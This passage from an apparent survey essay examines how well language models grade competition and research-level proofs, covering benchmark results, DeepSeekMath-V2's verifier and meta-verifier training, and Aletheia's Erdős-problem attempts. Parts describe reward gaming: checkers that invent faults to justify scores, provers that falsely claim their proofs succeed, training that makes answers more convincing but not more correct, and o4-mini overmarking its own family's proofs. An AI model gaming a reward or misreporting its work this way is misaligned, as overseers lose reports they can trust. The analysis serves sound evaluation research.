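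o4-mini came closer to the experts, with one striking pattern. It overmarked the four OpenAI models, including itself, by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Style may be part of the reason, since the experts found the solutions of o3-mini and o1-pro clear and easy to follow, and a clearly written wrong proof may attract credit it doesn't deserve.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts

A few months later, models looked much better on a simpler task. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges, all with experience of the IMO or the final stages of selection for it, label 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six models had written the proofs, which covered 1,010 competition problems. Two people judged about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or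 both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

The researchers tested models on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time from a single reading and 90.8% when it took the majority of five readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% and o4-mini 83.8% from a single reading. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a checker would get by rejecting every proof.

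Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people. The agreement figures support this if human errors are independent. In that case 5% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect checker would match only 95% of them, and GPT-5's 90.8% agreement would correspond to a true accuracy of about 95%, the same as a human judge's. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, and two people who both miss one still agree, so the labels may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

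Accuracy also doesn't show what share of the proofs a model accepts are invalid. GPT-5's 90.8% accuracy means it made about 27 mistakes on 292 proofs. If all of them were false acceptances, about 20% of the proofs it accepted would be invalid, whereas none would be if they were all false rejections.

The improvement over the USAMO results can't be due only to newer models, since o4-mini marked proofs in both studies. The researchers also credit clearer instructions, a larger set of problems and the easier task of giving a verdict instead of a mark. Three of the four models tested on one another's proofs were least accurate when judging their own. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and about 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs.

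### What a marking scheme adds

Models find it harder to match experts' marks out of seven, and their success depends heavily on what they are given along with the proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a dataset of 435 proofs written by three models, each of which attempted the same 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts marked the proofs. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

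Six models then marked the proofs under four conditions. Here are the results for o3, which came closest to the experts:

| Given to o3 with the problem and the proof | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Average overmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

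The marking scheme helped all six models more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 overmarked the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model without this material has trouble judging how much progress a failed proof makes. This would also explain why reference solutions made little difference in the Open Proof Corpus, where models only have to judge whether a proof is correct, not assign partial credit. With reference solutions, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%.

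Some of the benefit comes from learning the experts' conventions. When the researchers replaced the experts' marking schemes with newly generated ones, o3's marks moved further from the experts', even though the experts had been free to depart from their schemes. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a similar effect in university teaching. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87% of their grades for solution quality, but a model agreed with the graduates on only 67% and with the undergraduates on only 63%. Many of these disagreements came from stricter marking rather than missed errors, with the model penalising a real mistake more heavily or deducting points for skipped steps that the course allowed.

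Ma and colleagues used these results to build ProofGrader, which has o3 grade each proof five times with both documents and takes the median score. Its average error is 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a typical single score. The small gain suggests that the five scores share most of their errors.

### Single marks and averages

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model solutions to 30 olympiad problems with human marks. A model sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four grades are about equally common, so random guessing scores about 25%. The best model, o3, scored 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

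Yet in the same study, an automatic marker built on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 14 public models average marks on these 30 problems that had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages. One reason for the high correlation is that the marker had reference solutions and marking guidelines. Averaging also hides errors. If a marker's errors on individual proofs are independent and typically about two points, the error in an average over 30 proofs is typically 2/√30, or less than 0.4 points. And the correlation doesn't fall if the marker gives every proof a point too many. So a marker can rank models reliably and still be unreliable at judging whether a particular proof is correct.

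### Planted errors and weighted kappa

Researchers cannot control what kind of error a model makes when it writes a wrong proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They drew target marks at random and chose errors so that each solution would lose the corresponding points. The resulting 48 solutions, called Trojan-Bench(H), contain 71 errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation slips. Two experts marked the set.

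The study's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − D/C.

D is the average squared difference between their marks for the same proof. C is the average squared difference when every mark from one marker is paired with every mark from the other. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 7, 7, 0 and 0:

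| Checker's marks | Exact matches | D | C | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 0, 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 0.98 |
| 7, 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 4 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.50 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2 of 4 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |

Squaring the errors makes one seven-point error count far more than two one-point errors. A checker that gives every proof full marks scores 0, even though it matches the expert on half of them.

The two experts' marks agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and none reached that level. The next table shows some of these models, with each mark averaged over 16 readings. Where a model has both versions, the figures are for extended reasoning. "Bias" is the average number of points by which the model overmarked or undermarked.

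| Model | κ with reference and scheme | κ without | Bias with | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
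| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

The best score was 0.69 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 0.53 without them. From a single reading, the best scores were 0.64 and 0.51, respectively.

With 48 solutions, sampling error alone makes a kappa near 0.7 uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 is weak evidence that people mark better than models. The average differences in marks are stronger evidence, because the two experts differed by 0.62 points while even the closest model was 1.23 points from the expert mark.

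The reported human kappa of 0.76 may also be too low. The experts' marks had a correlation of 0.89 and a root-mean-square difference of 1.09 points. On marks as spread out as these, both figures imply a kappa of about 0.89. The 0.76 may be an average of separate kappas for the six problems, which would be lower because marks vary less within a problem.

In the bias columns, supporting material reduced GPT-5's overmarking on ProofBench from 1.03 points to 0.30, but on the planted errors it turned undermarking into overmarking. The kind of proof probably explains the difference. Many of the ProofBench proofs were poor attempts, and a marking scheme makes clear how little they achieve. A damaged copy of the reference solution still contains most of what the scheme requires, so a model that looks for familiar phrases will award the points. Ospanov and colleagues give a similar explanation for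 why some smaller models did better without the scheme. In principle, the reference solution should have made the planted errors easier to find, because a marker could compare the two texts and examine only the differences.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, MABGrader. A model first writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, and then rates how fair the defences are over repeated rounds. To choose which mark to rate next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

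(average rating so far) + c√(2 ln t / N),

where t is the round, N is the number of times it has tried that mark, and c controls how much it favours marks it has rarely tried. Across four models, this raised the average kappa to 0.55, from 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 readings that used ProofGrader's instructions. The strongest of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed at 0.66, so the method helped weaker markers catch up without improving on the best one.

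All the tested models are older than Claude Fable 5, which helped find the Jacobian counterexample, so the scores are not an upper limit on what models can do now.

### Choosing among 16 proofs

An imperfect marker can still help pick the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Various checkers, also built on o3, then chose one proof per problem. The table gives the experts' average mark for the chosen proofs.

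| Method of choosing | Average mark out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong checker | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Highest expert mark | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple checker and the experts, even though its marks are off by nearly a point on average. Choosing requires only that better proofs of the same problem get higher marks. If two proofs deserve 5 and 1 and the marker gives them 6 and 3, it still chooses the better one. A right-or-wrong checker has no basis for choosing among proofs when it accepts several or rejects all 16.

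The result is weaker evidence about certifying proofs. Even when the experts chose from the 16 proofs for each problem, the average score was 4.62, so for some problems no proof earned full marks. ProofGrader still picks one for those problems, and picking a failed proof worth three points over one worth zero raises the average without producing a correct proof. ProofGrader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which an unsolved problem doesn't have. Without them, o3 chose significantly worse proofs.

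Dekoninck and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which only correct proofs counted. o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems, and 26% of them were correct. When it chose one proof per problem by giving each proof a verdict or a mark, about 36% of its choices were correct. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, 47% were correct. So a model can improve on its typical attempt by checking its own proofs, but even with pairwise comparison, more than half of the proofs o4-mini chose were wrong.

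Pairwise comparison did worse than ProofGrader in the other study, possibly because the marking scheme gives a marker a fixed standard for each proof. Without a scheme, deciding which of two proofs is better may be easier than giving either of them a mark.

### Comparing proving with marking

These studies seem to offer a direct answer to whether checking is easier than finding, since some of them measure the same model at both. Luong and colleagues even used the same 30 problems:

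| Model | Proving: share of available points | Marking: correct category | Marking: average error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

Four of the models score higher at marking than at proving, while the strongest prover scores lower. These percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing among four equally common categories scores 25%, while a random string of symbols earns nothing as a proof. With two categories, guessing would score 50%, and the same models would probably get higher marking scores.

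The same problem arises when models judge individual steps instead of whole proofs. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a checker that approves every step would score the share of steps that are correct, so only the excess over that share is evidence of checking ability.

Accuracy also depends on what share of the proofs are valid. A checker that accepts 70% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones is right 83% of the time if 36% of the proofs are valid, as in the Open Proof Corpus test, but only 74% of the time if 80% are valid. Test sets often consist of models' own attempts, so this share changes as provers improve, and the remaining errors may also become harder to see. Reporting the rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately removes the effect of the changing share, but not the effect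 of subtler errors.

A third difficulty is that the reference solution gives away the hard part of the problem, or in Gowers's terms, all the hints at once. A model that marks with a reference solution has to compare two arguments, or map an unfamiliar one onto the marking scheme, while the prover had to find an argument. A fair comparison would require marking without the reference solution.

Knowing just the final answer makes a proof easier to check. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) chose problems with known answers partly to make the task easier for a weaker checker, which then had to confirm that the solution was complete. Checking the answer alone is not enough, since in the Open Proof Corpus only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a correct proof.

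Comparing how models rank at proving and marking is safer. In the IMO results, the gold version of Gemini Deep Think earned more than three times as many points as o3 for proving, but it chose the correct category slightly less often when marking. Its average marking error was the smallest among the five models, so the marking ranking depends on the measure. The solutions came from Google's internal models, so the Gemini models may have been at a disadvantage as markers if they judge related models' proofs as poorly as their own.

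*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) covers more recent models, with 31 proving tasks and 91 checking tasks on the same 31 problems. Its overall checking score combines how many valid proofs a model accepts with how many invalid ones it rejects. The rank correlation between proving and overall checking scores was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the first nine models in its results, proving scores ranged from 30 to 62, while checking scores stayed around 60.

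Proving ability correlated much more strongly with rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The knowledge needed to write a rigorous proof may also help a model find errors, or strong provers may simply be stricter. A checker that rejects everything also rejects every invalid proof, and GPT-5.5, one of the strongest provers, rejected many valid proofs too. To separate skill from strictness, one could adjust each model's instructions until all the models falsely reject the same share of valid proofs, then compare how often they accept invalid ones.

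## Training a prover with its own proof checker

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts at a task and making the high-reward attempts more likely. When a problem has a known numerical answer, a program can compute the reward by comparing answers. A proof has no such answer, so the developer needs a checker, which is usually another language model. If a model judged proofs no better than it wrote them, training it on its own scores would improve it little. Training a prover against a checker built from the same base model therefore tests in practice whether checking a proof is easier than finding one.

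Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran this test in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They observed that models trained on final answers often declare proofs with obvious flaws valid, so these models had no advantage at checking over proving that training could use. The team tried to create that advantage by training the checker first.

### Learning to mark proofs

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or severe gap.

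The checker sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the reward for an analysis in the correct format is

1 − |s′ − s|.

The list of faults doesn't affect the reward in this formula. A checker can often guess that a proof is bad from its length or topic, and it still gets the full reward if it then makes up an error to justify a score of 0. Correct verdicts with bad reasons are common even in strong models. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. It rejected only 55.1% of the invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation.

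To discourage invented faults, Shao and colleagues had experts rate a set of analyses and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It gives an analysis 0 if none of the reported faults is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the first checker's score for the proof doesn't fit the faults. The meta-verifier doesn't look for errors the first checker missed, so an analysis that reports no faults passes even if the proof is plainly wrong.

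Multiplying the old reward by the meta-verifier's rating gives the new one. For a proof that the experts scored 0, the rewards are:

| Checker's analysis | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with a real fatal error | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with an invented error | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0.5, with one real and one invented error | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score 1, with no errors reported | 0 | 0 |

The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The unchanged accuracy suggests that better analyses did not help the checker tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

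In a similar comparison in *AdvancedMathBench*, a checker rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1%. The test set had 94 proofs, so the difference is at most four or five proofs. The clearer benefit of a meta-verifier is that people and models can rely on the reported faults when they revise a proof or label it for further training.

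### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The prover starts as a copy of the trained checker and learns from the checker's scores. Yet when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof Y, the prover writes an analysis Z in the checker's format, with its own score s′. The reward is

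R = R_format · (αR_Y + βR_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z).

R_format is 1 if the response follows the format and 0 otherwise. R_Y is the checker's score s for the proof, R_meta(Z) is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, α is 0.76 and β is 0.24.

| Checker's score for the proof | Prover's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with a real fault | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
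| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with a real fault | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0 |

The prover gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and 1 for repairing it. It is also given the marking rules, so it does best by finding and fixing as many faults as it can before submitting the proof.

The formula rewards agreement with the checker, which can be wrong. Suppose the prover can detect a fatal flaw in its proof, and the checker misses such flaws with probability q. Ignoring half marks, the self-assessment scores 0.24q on average if the prover rates the proof correct and 0.24(1 − q) if it reports the flaw. Reporting the flaw therefore scores higher only if the checker catches such flaws more than half the time. The proof itself also receives 0.76 whenever the checker misses the flaw, so the formula rewards errors that are hard to detect.

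### Keeping the checker ahead of the prover

Shao and colleagues worried that the gap between checking and proving would close as the prover improved. Suppose a prover writes 100 proofs, of which 50 are valid, 40 have a conspicuous error and 10 have a subtle one. The checker catches 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so it accepts 13 of the 50 invalid proofs, or 26%. Training then removes 36 of the 40 conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones. The same checker now accepts about 9 of the 14 remaining invalid proofs, or 67%. It catches each kind of error as often as before, but most of the remaining errors are subtle ones that it usually misses, so its marks now give the prover little information about them.

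*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which the checker stayed fixed while the prover learned. The checker's error rate rose, and the prover did worse on all five benchmarks than when both learned.

Training can also make errors more convincing without making the model more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model judge its own answers to school-level word problems and trained it to prefer those it approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy slightly without inflating approvals.

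Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. This left room for a large gap between approval rate and accuracy, since the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason at length, the gap was only about 9 percentage points. False acceptances fell from 72% to 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. That remedy doesn't work for proofs, because two valid proofs of a theorem may have little in common, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of an error.

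DeepSeek's answer was to spend more computation on checking. After each round of training, the checker labels the prover's new proofs as follows:

1. The checker analyses each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier reviews it m times, and a majority vote decides whether the faults are real.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive this review, the proof gets that score.
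4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

The checker then trains on these labels, which entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

If a single reading has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 independent readings will catch it 99.9% of the time. The meta-verifier then only has to confirm the flaw. Retraining teaches the checker to find in one reading flaws that previously took many, so checking stays ahead of proving partly because it gets more computation per proof.

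Extra readings don't help when the model misses a flaw every time. The procedure labels the flawed proof 1, and retraining then teaches the checker to approve similar ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a later system from NVIDIA. Three versions of the system's model read a proof eight times each, and all 24 readings gave it full marks. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion.

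The labels also have to cover new proofs as the prover changes. In *V_1* (2026), a model that learned to check its latest answers to programming problems did better than one that learned to check answers collected before training.

### Competition results

For hard problems, the final DeepSeek model both writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each later round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of the analyses from its checks, and writes a revision for every pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

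| Competition | Problems solved in full | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024, China's national olympiad | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate competition | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

Mathematical experts marked these proofs. Both olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is higher than the best human score of 90. DeepSeek used its own checker to compare the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, and to show that repeated revision improves proofs. Those results are weaker evidence because the prover was trained to earn high marks from such a checker.

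The experts' marks are hard to explain if training taught the prover only to write convincingly, but they don't show how much it learned from its own checking, because the experts' scores brought in outside knowledge and the search used a great deal of computation. Measuring how much the prover improved in the last two rounds, when no new human labels were added, would test this more directly, but the paper reports results only for the final model.

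*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. The experiment started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The model then practised revising its answers using comments from a fixed checker, and earned a reward when the final answer was correct. Its success rate on first attempts without the checker rose by about 30% in relative terms. It evidently learned something from the comments that it had not learned from rewards for correct answers alone. But the tasks had known answers, so the checker didn't have to supply the reward, whereas for proofs it does.

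DeepSeek's results also provide some evidence about certifying proofs. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and the model typically identified real faults in its proofs for the others. Only 20 problems were fully solved across the three competitions. Even if no wrong proof passed, that is too few to rule out a 14% error rate among accepted proofs. At that rate, all 20 would still be correct about one time in twenty.

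### Mathematics or style?

A checker can score better for reasons that have little to do with finding mathematical errors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested for this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on about 3,000 human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it each time its verdict matched the human one. They then tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and on solutions to 19 hard problems with known whole-number answers. Half of the solutions to each of these problems reached the correct answer.

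The table also includes the same model without this training but with stricter instructions to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified. Each verdict is the majority of five readings.

| | Before training | After training | Strict instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were valid | 22.9% | 54.0% | 57.6% |
| Valid proofs accepted | nearly 100% | 94.6% | 87.1% |
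| Accepted solutions with the correct answer | 60.4% | 62.6% | 64.9% |
| Solutions with the correct answer accepted | 67.4% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

The first two rows imply that, after training, the checker accepted about three quarters fewer invalid competition proofs while still accepting nearly all the valid ones.

On the problems with known answers, the checker mostly became stricter. Since half of the solutions had the correct answer, the table implies that the untrained checker accepted 67% of those and 44% of the rest. After training, it accepted 17% and 10%, respectively. Some of the new rejections may be right, because a correct answer can come with a bad argument. But a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so if the checker had become better at finding errors, a larger share of the solutions it accepted should have had correct answers. That share rose from 60.4% to 62.6%,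 which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the checker learned to recognise features of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and to apply a stricter standard. The last column supports this, since changing the instructions had much the same effect as training. A missing justification is a real fault in a competition proof, not just a matter of style. But looking for such features does little to catch a false step in a fully explained argument.

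Some of the improvement could also come from clues unrelated to whether a proof is valid. Gemini wrote most of the valid proofs among the 204, so a checker could do well by recognising Gemini's writing. The Open Proof Corpus test set contains similar clues. A simple classifier, working from a numerical summary of each problem and proof, judged 75.3% of the proofs correctly, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

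An even cruder rule rejected any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle and accepted the rest only if they contained a row of three dashes. It was right 65.1% of the time, beating GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry and OpenAI's stronger models used dashes to separate sections.

The summary of the version presented at the 2026 ICML conference repeats the conclusion that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably improve a checker's grasp of the underlying mathematics. A stronger base model did help. With the same instructions but without this training, 86.2% of the solutions that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B accepted had the correct answer.

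The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded the checker only for its verdicts and had no meta-verifier, so they tested only the first stage of DeepSeek's method. They also used a smaller model and noisy labels. Shao and colleagues had already concluded that a checker rewarded only for its scores can invent its reasons. The later stages of their method produced a prover that impressed human markers, which is good evidence that a checker can help a prover improve. The checker can do this as long as it gives better proofs higher marks on average.

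Certifying a proof requires much more. Mahdavi and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs a weaker model had written for two hard USAMO problems. GPT-5 accepted seven of them, although all 48 had critical errors. Providing a reference solution or taking the majority verdict from five readings did not fix this.

### The method in 2026

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes Speciale, a general-purpose model that used DeepSeekMath-V2's techniques and reached the gold-medal threshold on the IMO 2025 problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model on data that included about 400,000 examples of Speciale writing proofs and about 400,000 of it checking them. The smaller model scored 35 out of 42 on the same problems. One of the authors, a former IMO gold medallist, marked every solution except the one to Problem 2, whose long coordinate calculations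 would have been hard for a person to verify. A language model marked that solution using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and gave it all 7 points. Without those points, the total would be 28.

A prover can learn from a separate checker instead of its own. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. They then rewarded it based on marks from a separate model, which used marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. The prover improved and outperformed much larger open models. The researchers chose this method over DeepSeek's partly because DeepSeek's was expensive and needed human judgments at several stages, and because DeepSeek hadn't released its training data.

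Moshkov and colleagues followed DeepSeek's reward more closely but set α to 1 and β to 0, which removes the term that rewards honest self-assessment. They also trained a separate version of their model to imitate about 415,000 examples of proving, revising and checking. More than half were examples of checking, and another 52,000 were examples of reviewing earlier judgments, as a meta-verifier does.

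They compared these versions as checkers on 300 proofs, many of them difficult cases. A jury of three other companies' models supplied the verdicts treated as correct, so the rates are only as reliable as that jury. Each version read a proof eight times and accepted it only if it gave full marks every time.

| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
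| Version rewarded for its proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 readings | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Rewarding a model for its proofs mainly made it a stricter checker. The general model was 2.4 times as likely to accept a valid proof as an invalid one, and the rewarded version was 2.9 times as likely. The ratio was about 7 for the version trained on examples and about 17 for the two trained versions together, though these ratios depend on a few accepted invalid proofs.

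Such a strict panel would be a poor grader, since it rejects four out of five valid proofs. In a search, however, a false rejection usually only delays success, because the proof is still there to revise or submit at the end, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

The system took part officially in IMO 2026 and scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. The panel accepted proofs for four of the six problems, and the official markers gave all four full marks. The panel never accepted a proof for the other two, and the system's best attempts at them earned one point each.

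## Open problems without an answer key

The official markers at IMO 2026 knew how to solve the problems before they read any proofs. An open problem has no reference solution or marking scheme, so an expert has to work through the whole argument. Few people know any one topic well enough to do this. A model can attempt hundreds of open problems in a week, so its developers need a checker to select which attempts the experts will read.

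### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect the problems Paul Erdős posed throughout his career. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved. "Open" on the site means little more than that a professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

From 2 to 9 December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a system based on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems still marked open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how Aletheia generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. One part writes a solution and another looks for errors in it. If the checker finds any, the system revises the solution or starts again. It continues until a solution passes the check, it gives up or time runs out. It can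 also call external tools, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of graded candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Candidates the checker passed | 212 | |
| Candidates people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
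| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The other 12 candidates were ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they sacrificed some accuracy to narrow the candidates to 27 quickly. Specialists then examined those 27 closely.

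Such complete figures are rare. Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues reported their failures prominently.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia misread an ambiguous term, such as "convolution" (additive or Dirichlet), because nobody had given it the website's conventions. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording was flawed.

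A checker that only judges whether a proof establishes the stated claim should pass all 50, and a formal checker would. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Joseph Myers commented that formalising the solutions could help separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones, but would do little to show whether the proved statements were interesting.

An agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) had to prove its results in Lean, and it resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems. Lean checked the proofs, so no expert had to look for logical errors in them. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. For the rest, the agent settled only a variant, a single part of the problem, or the problem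 under one reading of a word such as "density".

Of Aletheia's 13 solutions to the intended questions, five were references to solutions already in the literature, and four more were correct arguments that turned out to have a published precedent. The number that seemed new was once as high as nine. It fell to four because the team and outside experts found earlier solutions, not because they found mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an intermediate count of five. Feng and colleagues found it harder to search for earlier solutions than to check the proofs. For instance, the answer to Problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

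Experts did not always agree on whether a solution was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051, the most interesting of the four new results, and four accepted it. The graders disagreed over an important step that Aletheia had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The four thought any reader could fill the gap, but the fifth thought the step wasn't rigorous enough. Discussion did not resolve the disagreement, and the team ended up using a solution from another run.

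### How many proofs an expert must read

Aletheia's checker passed more than two flawed solutions for every correct one. It could still have judged most attempts correctly, since valid proofs may have been rare among them.

Suppose a share p of N candidates are valid, and write a for the checker's false acceptance rate and r for its false rejection rate. The checker accepts Np(1 − r) valid proofs and N(1 − p)a invalid ones. An expert who reads everything it accepts therefore reads

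1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r))

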